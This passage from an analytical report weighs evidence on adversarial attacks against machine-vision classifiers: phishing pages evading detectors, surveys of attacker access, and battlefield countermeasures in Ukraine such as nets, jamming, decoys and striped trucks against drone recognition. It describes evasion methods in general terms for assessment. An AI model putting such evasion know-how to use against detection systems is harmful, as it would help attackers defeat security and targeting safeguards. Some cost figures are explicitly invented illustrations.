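They then turned to a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as recognising logos and finding login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain for human analysts to review. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial attacks. The others were unlike the training data, for instance because a site had a new logo.

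The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 suspicious pages, sometimes several on one page. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages, left it out on 16, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades. Blurring a logo to fool a classifier is still an adversarial attack in the broad sense, but it requires no mathematics or knowledge of the model.

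This result supports the sceptics, because a phisher has a much easier job than a truck crew. The phisher controls every pixel of the page and doesn't have to worry about printers, mud or viewing distance. Even so, phishers often used simple tricks, which seemed to work some of the time.

The way the researchers picked the pages weakens the result, though. They looked only at pages the detector was unsure about, but a good computed attack can make a model confidently wrong. The sample would not have included a phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they can't tell a computed attack from an educated guess by looking at it, and that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. The study shows that simple methods are in regular use but, despite its title, not that nobody uses complicated ones.

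### Feedback, time and skill

Facebook's defences against spam, which the same paper describes, give attackers very little to learn from. The system checks whether a script is posting, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like an ordinary user's. The last layer checks the content itself and contains most of the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. Similarly, a truck crew that survives a drone attack normally can't tell why the attack failed.

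Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The entrants had good feedback, because the detectors returned a score for every page submitted. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. They switched to altering the pages' code by hand when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries. They finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, had finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts are a poor measure of what an attack requires, because they leave out time and skill.

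The point about query counts is fair, but the contest is weaker evidence that skill beats computation. The winners gave up their original plan because the ranking rewarded teams for making fewer queries. An army testing patterns on a captured drone has no such reason to limit its queries.

The paper quotes a commercial explanation from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. In Berlin's view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, rather than computing a single attack. An army that paints one computed pattern on a thousand trucks has the same problem, because every truck carries the same mark.

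### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can see of their systems and do to them. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks: evasion, two ways of tampering with training data, copying a model, and two ways of extracting information about a model's training data. Each attack was possible against some respondents' systems.

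Evasion with full knowledge of the model was possible against only 4.1% of the systems, and black-box evasion against 34.6%. The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries open to an outsider | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
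| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, since most of the attacks need a number of queries that few respondents allow. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. About 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks.

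Two less prominent results are closer to the military case. In 7.4% of systems, outsiders could submit inputs but not see outputs, which is roughly the position of troops under a drone. And 48.1% of respondents adapted a model that somebody else had trained, so weaknesses inherited from public backbones are probably common in industry.

The 4.1% figure should not be applied to weapons, because an enemy can capture them. The survey asked about access that owners knew outsiders had, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher.

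### The catalogue of supposed real attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) checked how real the ATLAS cases were. They excluded cases with no other documentation and cases in which people had found the weakness by hand, then added some well-known papers that presented their attacks as practical, for a total of eight cases.

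| Target | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Text taken from the product's list of trusted programs made malware look harmless | Outsiders who reported the flaw |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Data the filter left in emails allowed outsiders to build a copy and practise on it | Outsiders who reported the flaw |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Outsiders who reported the flaw |
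| Face recognition | A printed patch on a hat hid the wearer's identity | Researchers |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made the system accept the wrong person | Researchers |
| Machine translation | Queries allowed outsiders to copy the model for one pair of languages | Researchers |
| Chinese government tax system | Stolen photos and deepfakes passed a face check, and the fraud brought in $77 million | Criminals |
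| Google search | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | A competitor |

The tax fraud is the only clear case of criminals attacking a working model for money. The criminals used fake videos of real people, and Raff and colleagues mention no attempt to compute an attack on the face-recognition model. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints or in-person registration would have been a better safeguard than a hardened model. They object to the hat because anyone who sees its conspicuous patch can tell that the wearer is trying to hide.

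The mix of cases partly reflects who publishes. Researchers publish successful attacks to get credit, while criminals keep theirs secret so that the flaws aren't fixed. A public catalogue would therefore contain mostly researchers' work even if criminals were just as active.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to harden their models, but their exceptions cover much of military use. They think hardening is most useful when someone has already stolen the model or its data, or when customers receive a copy that an attacker can take apart. Cylance's antivirus software was in that position, and so is a drone that carries its own recognition model. They also single out governments, because hostile states have the resources to pursue many kinds of attack at once. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way into companies that fix only their ordinary security problems.

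Their cost model extends the earlier break-even calculation for hardening to cases where attacks cause costlier errors. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, that hardening lowers this by $z$, and that a share $p$ of inputs are attacks. If an error caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, their model implies that hardening pays when

$$p\,k\,(A-z) > (1-p)\,z$$

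With $A$ at 95% and $z$ at 5 percentage points, attacks must make up more than 5.3% of inputs for hardening to be worthwhile if all errors are equally harmful, but only about 0.55% if an error under attack is ten times as harmful. $k$ could be well above 1 because the enemy chooses which vehicles get the computed pattern and would presumably start with missile launchers and command posts, although a given tank is equally dangerous whether software misses it because of the pattern or because of rain. The formula overstates the benefit of hardening, because it leaves out the cost of training and assumes that a hardened model defeats every attack apart from its ordinary errors.

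### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some newer papers repeat the earlier conclusion without adding much evidence for it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, from Sandia National Laboratories, cites Apruzzese and colleagues and says that an attacker with network access will often find ordinary hacking more practical than a computed attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) ran about 2,200 experiments on software that detects network intrusions. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, though they call such access "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query these systems.

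The Sandia paper describes real attacks on machine-learning software. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The files exploited a known weakness in a storage format to run the attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Similar files were still appearing in early 2025. These attackers were interested in machine learning, but they exploited the software around the model and did not need the model to make mistakes.

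*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that the argument over gradients may be too narrow. An attacker without gradients could still search a model systematically for weaknesses by making random changes to a file, much as Square Attack does with photographs. So even if criminals never compute gradients, they may be doing more than guessing.

### From criminals to armies

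The civilian record supports fairly well the general rule that attackers tend to choose the easiest method that works. The rule probably holds for armies too, though the easiest method may be different for them.

A phisher can replace a failed page for almost nothing and make money even if most pages fail. Soldiers risk a truck on every trial, so they would do better to use smoke or a net, or to develop a pattern in advance on a captured copy of the model.

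States are better placed than most criminals to work from a captured copy, because they routinely collect enemy equipment and can pay specialists for years. They also have more reason to persist, since a fraudster who meets a good detector can look for an easier victim, while an army has to deal with whatever drones the enemy flies. Once a state has a readable copy of the model, computing the pattern is probably one of the cheaper steps. Printing it, fitting it to hundreds of vehicles and replacing it after the enemy updates the software would cost far more, and the civilian record includes no comparable effort.

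However, even the phishers could eventually learn whether the detector had caught a page, by subscribing to the company's product and waiting to see if the page appeared on its blocklist. Soldiers often get less feedback than that, so a state without a captured copy of the system it is attacking may be worse placed than an ordinary criminal.

### How much the lack of reports proves

A computed attack reaches the public record only if the victim notices it, works out what it was and tells someone. Suppose the chances of these are 30%, 20% and 20%. Each attack then has a 1.2% chance of becoming public, and the chance that 50 attacks produce no reports at all is

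$$(1-0.012)^{50} \approx 0.55$$

Someone who initially thought 50 attacks and no attacks equally likely should still put the chance of 50 at about 35% after hearing of none. The percentages are invented, but they show that a short list of incidents rules out little when detection is poor. Grosse and colleagues tried to measure one of them by asking respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

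Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey of their own in which practitioners reported real cases of evasion and of tampering with training data.

Attacks in war are probably even less likely to be noticed and disclosed. A drone that misses its target may leave no recording, and both sides have reasons to keep quiet about what works. However, a pattern on a vehicle is harder to hide than a few altered pixels on a web page, because anyone with a camera can photograph it.

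## Combat records of smoke, nets, jamming and decoys

Both armies in Ukraine use nets, jammers and dummy weapons every day, which supports the sceptics' view that soldiers prefer crude methods. This daily use is weaker evidence that crude methods defeat machine vision, because most of the drones they stop have a human pilot.

To destroy a truck, a drone and its operators have to see it, recognise it as a target, steer towards it and strike it. Cheap methods such as smoke, nets, jamming and decoys interfere with different stages of this process.

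| Method | Stage it attacks | Against a human pilot | Against a drone that steers by its own vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Seeing | Works while the cloud lasts | Works while the cloud lasts |
| Camouflage net | Seeing and recognising | Works | Usually works |
| Anti-drone net | Striking | Works | Works |
| Jamming | Steering | Works on radio links but not on fibre-optic cable | Fails once the drone has locked on |
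| Decoy | Recognising | Works if it looks real | Works if it resembles the training pictures |
| Computed pattern | Recognising | No direct effect | Works if it fools that model |

### Smoke

Smoke absorbs and scatters light on its way to the camera. The share that gets through is $e^{-\tau}$, where the optical depth $\tau$ grows with the density and thickness of the cloud. At an optical depth of 3.5, only 3% of the light gets through, which hides a target equally well from a pilot and a vision model. Optical depth also depends on the wavelength. If the same cloud has an optical depth of 0.35 at the longer wavelengths a thermal camera uses, 70% gets through and a warm engine still stands out. Some military smokes block both visible light and these longer wavelengths.

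A crew has to spot the drone early enough to use smoke, and the wind may carry the cloud away. Late smoke may not help a parked truck at all, since a drone already diving at the truck can hit it without seeing it. There are no good public figures for what smoke costs in Ukraine or how many drones it defeats, so the case for it rests mostly on physics and long military habit.

### Nets over roads

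Anti-drone nets work by physically stopping the drone. Michigan Public (2026) describes white netting over the town of Izium that tangles the propellers of drones diving at cars and people. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian army's news outlet, reports in *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026) that nets also make it harder for pilots to aim and reduce the effect of dropped munitions.

Ukraine protected more than 2,200 km of front-line road against drones between April 2025 and November 2026, according to defence ministry figures reported in UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a strategy for defensive lines through 2028 now makes protecting routes from drones a national priority.

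Netting costs about $40,000 per kilometre in Kherson region, according to a regional official cited in Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front*. Reuters' *Ukraine to cover 4,000 km of roads* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the defence minister set a target of covering 4,000 km of roads by the end of the year and announced an additional $37 million. At the Kherson price, that sum would cover about 925 km, and the whole target would cost $160 million.

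Nets also need repairs. A ministry statement, *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*, reports that crews covered 125 km of road in February 2026 and restored 55 km of existing structures, so repairs made up nearly a third of that month's work by length, though ArmyInform says upkeep is neither complex nor expensive.

It is unclear how many trucks the nets save. ArmyInform says only that the nets on one route have caught "more than one enemy drone". That is weak evidence, given that Russia uses 2,500 to 2,700 drones a week in Kherson region alone, by the regional governor's count. Ukraine keeps building nets, which is better evidence that they work, though a government might also build them to reassure drivers. A fair test would compare losses on similar roads with and without nets, but officials have probably netted the most dangerous roads first.

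### Jamming

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most useful figures on jamming, taken from a pilot's own records of six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In 43% of the team's sorties, the drone hit the intended target and the warhead exploded. Russian jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, and Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about brought it down in another 3%.

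Russian jammers brought down 31 of every 100 drone sorties, but some of those drones would have missed anyway. Of the other 69 sorties, 43 succeeded, or 62%. If the downed drones would otherwise have succeeded at the same rate, jamming saved about 19 targets per 100 sorties.

That estimate leaves out missions the team declined to fly. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%, so the team must have turned down roughly 30% to 53% of requests, some because of jamming. But commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the loss rate. Jajcay does not give the number of sorties, and one team's experience may not be typical.

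Jammers also disrupt the satellite navigation that long-range drones use. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relays a figure from the Institute for the Study of War for Russia's Shahed-type drones over two months. The data come from the Ukrainian side, and the loss of a drone does not always save a target. Some of the lost drones may have carried no explosives, because Russia mixes unarmed decoys into these attacks, as ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes.

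Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) reports that a jammer transmitting in all directions typically protects a radius of 200 to 300 m. A trench set weighs 20 to 50 kg and needs a generator and fuel. Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, estimates that a dense network along the 1,300 km front would cost about $120.5 million, or some $93,000 per kilometre. The estimate is not independent, because Kvertus wants to build and sell the network. By August 2025 it had raised only a tenth of the money.

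Jammers also need frequent updating. One brigade examined the chip from a drone it had failed to jam and found that the chip could use any frequency from 300 to 1,100 MHz, so the brigade ordered equipment for frequencies the Russians had not yet adopted. Russian satellites can also locate jammers by their transmissions. Jammers can work badly with other cheap methods too, as when troops have hidden antennas under nets that block the signal.

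### How jamming encourages onboard vision

A drone can avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable or by steering itself. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes fibre-optic cable and computer vision as the two developments that have weakened electronic warfare. It finds that front-line units use AI for terminal guidance especially where jamming disrupts communications.

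The claim that fibre-optic drones made the jamming race obsolete in 2024 is overstated. Ukrainska Pravda reported in August 2025 that Russia would keep using many radio-controlled drones. But Schwennesen writes in *Eyewitness to war* that Ukraine's small drones have adapted to Russian interference with their control links, though video transmission remains a weak spot for both sides.

In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre (2024) recalls a demonstration of last-mile targeting that he saw on a visit to Ukraine. The drone hit its target after the pilot let go of the controls. Its simple software only tracked pixels, so a pattern designed to fool a detector would not have affected it. That reasoning does not apply to newer modules that recognise the object.

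Jamming therefore makes computed patterns more valuable, provided that the enemy responds with onboard recognition. Suppose that every drone has such a module, which takes over when the link fails. If jamming cuts the link in a share $j$ of attacks, the module then hits with probability $h$, and a pattern prevents a share $r$ of those hits, the number of trucks the pattern saves per 100 attacks is

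$$100\,j\,h\,r$$

With $j$ at 31%, $h$ at 62% and $r$ at 50%, the pattern saves about 10 trucks. If jamming cuts the link in 60% of attacks, it saves about 19. It saves none if there is no jamming or if the enemy switches to fibre-optic cable, because in both cases a pilot steers all the way. Jajcay says that a drone with 10 km of cable costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that the cable snags on obstacles and makes the drone harder to fly. If onboard modules become cheaper and more reliable than cable, more armies will probably adopt them in response to jamming.

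### Decoys

A decoy gives the enemy something to recognise. Ryan and Singer (2025) write in *The Future of Deception in War* that military deception can target a person, a machine or both, and this applies to decoys.

Decoy prices vary widely. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in 2023 that its dummy M777 howitzer cost less than $1,000 and was made largely of old sewer pipe, according to RBC-Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post reports that it takes about two weeks to build, so the price may not include all the labour. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, gives €30,000 to €150,000 for conventional military decoys. The Czech firm Inflatech sells an inflatable Leopard tank that weighs 44 kg and takes two people ten minutes to set up. The firm claims it looks real from a small reconnaissance drone at about 1,500 m, according to Janes (2023).

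The best-known decoy successes are poorly documented. An unnamed Ukrainian official told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*. In 2024 Russia apparently fired a $3 million Iskander missile at an inflatable rocket launcher, though Kyiv Post's source is a blogger. In *True to life but without the price tag*, Bell, Tarasova and Bairin report that Metinvest, which makes decoys, claims Russian forces have targeted hundreds of them. The company has an obvious interest in such a figure, and so does an army that wants its enemy to doubt every target.

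Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American officers Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison discuss more recent evidence about the American-made Patriot air defence system. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriots by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. Alexander and Burlison treat this discrepancy as proof that decoys work. Decoys could explain it, but Russia could also have exaggerated or counted a single damaged launcher as a whole system.

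Their explanation of why modest decoys are good enough is more convincing. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, in which painted wood can pass for a launcher. Crews stay nearby to move the dummies and tend them after a strike, as they would real equipment, which makes the deception more believable but adds labour and puts people at risk.

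Alexander and Burlison recommend decoys for American batteries in the 2026 war with Iran, where air defences are valuable and often in known positions. American Patriot battalions have no decoys of their own. Alexander and Burlison base their recommendation on Ukraine's experience and report no results from decoys in the Iran war.

*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* gives a widely repeated estimate that placing three decoys beside each real asset increases the enemy's use of munitions by 70% and halves the damage. If the enemy could not tell decoys from real equipment at all, a quarter of its shots would go to real equipment. With 70% more shots, damage would be 1.7 × 0.25 = 43% of its original level. Damage of 50% means that 29% of the shots go to real equipment, only slightly more than chance, so the estimate assumes nearly perfect decoys.

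Few decoys fool every sensor. Robitaille writes that they often fail to reproduce a vehicle's heat convincingly and that automated image recognition is getting better at spotting flaws. Britain sent Ukraine flat-packed decoys partly because newer Russian surveillance can distinguish inflatables from real equipment, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a report in *The Times*.

Whether a decoy saves money also depends on which weapon it attracts. A $1,000 dummy that draws a $3 million missile is a bargain. If it draws one of Jajcay's FPV drones, at about $500 a sortie, the army using the decoy has spent more than its enemy. The decoy may still be worth its price if the drone would otherwise have hit a real howitzer.

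### The Marines and the cardboard box

Most of these decoys fooled people. The best-known story of a crude disguise fooling a machine comes from an exercise that Phil Root of DARPA described to Scharre for a 2023 book. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes both men.

DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Eight Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the sensor and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

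The disguises worked because the system had been trained to recognize walking people, and a moving box was outside its training distribution. Nobody used computation to design the disguises. The box fooled the machine but would not have fooled an attentive guard, and in that respect it resembles an adversarial patch more than a camouflage net does.

The Marines had supplied the training data themselves, so they knew that it showed people walking. An enemy would usually lack this advantage, because a soldier facing an unfamiliar drone cannot be sure whether its training data included boxes and branches.

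Eight successes are also a small sample. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that detected such disguises 31% of the time would miss all eight about 5% of the time. The attempts were hardly independent, since two Marines shared one box, and the article gives no detection rate for people who approached normally. Scharre warned in 2023 that the result did not reflect the AI of that year. It remains good evidence that people can quickly find a model's blind spots by hand, but it is a poor guide to the models on current drones.

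### Comparing the cost per truck saved

Sceptics usually compare the price of a net or a dummy with the trouble of computing a pattern. A fairer comparison is the cost of each truck saved:

$$\frac{F + M + U + L}{A_0 h_0 - A_1 h_1}$$

Here $F$ is the cost of design, $M$ the cost of materials and fitting, $U$ the cost of upkeep, and $L$ the cost of extra labour and lost mobility. Without protection, the enemy makes $A_0$ attacks and each destroys a truck with probability $h_0$. With protection, these become $A_1$ and $h_1$. A conspicuous pattern increases $A_1$ by helping pilots find the truck.

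Suppose an army runs 200 trucks along 20 km of road for three months and expects 100 drone attacks. Jajcay's hit rate of 43% would mean 43 lost trucks, if every hit destroys one. That and the Kherson price for nets are the only published figures used here. The other assumptions are as follows:

- The net prevents half of the hits. Repairs cost $240,000 over the period, and delays cost $60,000.
- Thirty dummy trucks at $1,000 each draw 20 attacks that would otherwise have gone to real trucks. Replacements cost $10,000 and the crews who tend them $60,000.
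- The pattern costs $500,000 to design and test, and $300 per truck to print and fit. The army replaces it once. Onboard recognition guides 30% of the drones that hit, and the pattern defeats half of those. It also attracts 5% more attacks.

| Method | Total cost | Trucks saved | Cost per truck saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road net | $1,100,000 | 21.5 | $51,000 |
| Dummy trucks | $100,000 | 8.6 | $12,000 |
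| Computed pattern | $620,000 | 4.6 | $134,000 |

Under these assumptions, the crude methods are clearly better. Dummies are the cheapest, but the example overstates their value because a stationary dummy can stand in for a parked truck but not a moving one. The net saves the most trucks and would also protect ambulances and civilian cars.

The pattern becomes cheaper than the net at larger scale. If the army uses the same pattern on 2,000 trucks that face ten times as many attacks, the design cost stays at $500,000 and the cost per truck saved falls to about $37,000. The net's cost would stay at $51,000 per truck saved, because more roads would need more netting.

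That gain could disappear if the pattern made trucks easier to notice. The pattern cuts the hit rate by only 15%, because pilots steer most of the drones. If it attracted 18% more attacks, it would save no trucks.

### Adding paint to the cheap methods

Defenders of computed patterns can reply that an army can use them alongside cheaper methods. Once somebody has designed a pattern, protecting the 200 trucks costs only $120,000, or about $26,000 for each truck saved. An army that has already captured a drone and studied its software for other reasons may have done much of the expensive work.

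The paint pattern adds less protection where road nets are already up, because the nets save some of the trucks that the paint would have saved. In the example, the pattern then saves only 2.3 more trucks, at about $52,000 each, excluding the design cost. The pattern works better with jamming, which makes pilots hand over control to the software that the pattern can fool.

Printing a pattern on camouflage cloth that the army would buy anyway could avoid most of the fitting cost. The pattern would need muted colours to keep hiding the vehicle from people, which may make it less effective against a detector. A dummy's crew wants the enemy to find it, so they could add a bright pattern computed to raise the detector's confidence that the dummy is a truck.

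## Combat sightings of patterns aimed at machine vision

Russian forces have twice changed the look of their equipment in what outside observers interpret as attempts to mislead machine vision. They began laying tyres on the wings of bombers in about August 2023, and trucks with striped paint began to appear in late May 2026. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many attacks either change defeated, and no public evidence shows that a computer designed the patterns.

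### Tyres on bombers

On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. Newdick (2026) recounts the episode in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* for the defence site TWZ, which was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that find their targets by image matching.

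An image-matching weapon compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target. One common measure of the match is correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. If tyres cover a share $c$ of the plane with an unrelated pattern of equal contrast, the correlation over the plane falls from 1 to about $1-c$. Tyres over 40% of the plane would lower it to about 0.6. That might not be enough to make the weapon miss, since the plane's outline and the concrete around it still match. Ukraine could also load a newer picture that includes the tyres, which would work until the ground crew moved them.

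In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tyres on aircraft wings as a "classic unclassified example" during a discussion of AI models and data. Moore said that with tyres in place "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Moore's remark confirms only part of TWZ's theory, although Newdick treats it as confirmation. Moore was describing a weakness in object-recognition models, which work differently from systems that match a stored picture, though tyres could plausibly disrupt both. In the quoted remark, Moore doesn't explain why Russia put the tyres there or mention a weapon that missed because of them. The rubber might also stop small fragments. The remark is good evidence that ordinary objects can confuse some recognition models, but it doesn't show that the tyres saved any aircraft.

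Russia has tried other visual tricks. Newdick mentions warships in Crimea with shading that breaks up their outlines. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted flat decoys of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

### Stripes on trucks

By the spring of 2026, Ukrainian drones were attacking Russian supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that Oko Gora, a project that works from public sources, counted more than 60 trucks burnt on two highways in three weeks of May.

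One of the drones involved was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene attack drone that reportedly costs about $6,000 and has a form of last-mile targeting. RFE/RL adds that the drone's software may flag targets for the operator to choose from, so one operator could supervise several drones at once.

The first reports of striped trucks came at the end of May. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a 30 May Defense Express report on a KamAZ truck with black and white stripes. A day later, *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), on the Russian site www1.ru, described stripes of different widths over the cab, body and wheels. According to the article, the stripes were meant to counter the Hornet's optics, but nobody had yet reported how well they worked. Newdick describes a Ural truck with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both designs seem to be mostly white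 paint over the usual dark green, perhaps with some black. None of these reports gives the number of trucks Russia has painted.

Most coverage compares the stripes to dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Submarine crews estimated a ship's speed and heading from cues such as mast height and bow angle, and bold shapes made those cues harder to read. Defense Express objects that machine vision does not rely on the measurements that dazzle paint was designed to disrupt. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but the paint might still work for a different reason.

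### The dispute over whether the paint works

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks painting the trucks may be more effective than many people realise. He thinks the paint makes them out-of-distribution, meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the drone's classifier learned from. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would "certainly" affect a detector if its training pictures did not include them.

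De Cubber also explained why a military model might be unusually easy to confuse. Developers keep its categories narrow so that, for example, it doesn't label school buses as military buses. A model that relies heavily on green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles is less likely to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one, but for the same reason it may miss a repainted army truck. The argument is plausible given how such models learn, but neither expert reported a test on a striped truck. Humphreys expected any particular pattern to work only briefly because Ukraine could retrain its models.

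On 3 June, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment, dismissed the paint. United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Kolesnyk's promise that "we will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". Kolesnyk gave no figures, and only four days had passed since the Defense Express report, so there had been little time to collect any.

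Kolesnyk and Humphreys may both be right. Humphreys was talking about the classifier and accepted that a person can easily see through the disguise. A drone with a competent pilot could keep hitting striped trucks even if its software never recognised one.

Several pro-Russian bloggers were also sceptical. The channel Military Informant thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms, and Kirill Fedorov pointed out that they are useless against human-piloted drones. Charter 97 also reports that the channel Two Majors informally tested a picture of a striped truck on Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. All three recognised the truck and noticed the camouflage.

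That test is weak evidence about the Hornet. General-purpose AI services run on large servers, while a $6,000 drone has to run its recognition software on whatever computer it can carry. The drone must also find a truck that may fill only a small part of a moving picture, whereas someone who shows a chatbot a photograph of a truck has already found it and pointed the camera at it. Two Majors argued that the Hornet's simpler vision would also cope with the pattern, but apparently didn't test this.

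### Thermal cameras and human operators

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, argues that dazzle paint would offer trucks very little protection if drones mainly detect them by their heat. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, quotes Marijan as saying that the paint does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared.

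A thermal camera mostly misses a painted pattern, although the pattern may still have some effect. Dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint, so on a sunny day the dark stripes could become warmer and show up faintly. At shorter infrared wavelengths, a camera mostly records reflected light, so the pattern could remain visible. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds that the paint might itself reduce the truck's heat signature, or that crews might combine it with thermal camouflage. The pattern's effect also depends on how the drone combines its sensors. Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both kinds of camera, but public reports don't specify what the Hornet's recognition software uses.

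Human operators are a more serious problem for the paint. Newdick suggests that Russia is mainly trying to avoid detection while software searches for targets, because a striped truck is far more conspicuous to a person than a green one. On a road that civilians also use, the stripes may even convince an operator that a truck is military.

A simple model shows how much depends on the operator's attention. If software flags a truck with probability $s$ and the operator independently notices it with probability $o$, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

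$$1-(1-s)(1-o)$$

The table assumes that the software flags 70% of ordinary trucks, the figure Ukraine gives for its Avengers software, and that the paint cuts this to 35%. The operator's rates are invented, and the stripes more than double them in both cases.

| Operator | Notices a green truck | Notices a striped truck | Green truck found | Striped truck found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at several screens | 10% | 25% | 73% | 51% |
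| Watches one screen closely | 30% | 70% | 79% | 81% |

The paint helps the truck when the operator is busy but leaves it slightly worse off when the operator is attentive, even though the paint has halved the software's success rate. Paint of this kind should therefore become more useful as each operator supervises more drones, and most useful if no operator is watching.

A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. After the operator has chosen a striped truck, the stripes can still protect it if they make the drone lose its lock during the dive. However, bright stripes may make the truck easier for a simple pixel tracker to follow.

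### Reports since June 2026

Later reports have not settled the argument. In July, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, reported no measurements but repeated that an AI might not recognize a striped truck. The lab also noted that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones, and it expected tactics like the stripes to become common as AI takes over more of the work.

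In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (October 2026), Édouard Maurin argues that armies should try to deceive the enemy's software as well as its commanders. Maurin fought around Pokrovsk and has since founded a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial reason to promote the idea, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as his proposal, "not an observed result". No measured effect of the truck paint seems to have been made public by early December 2026.

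### Computed attack or improvised paint

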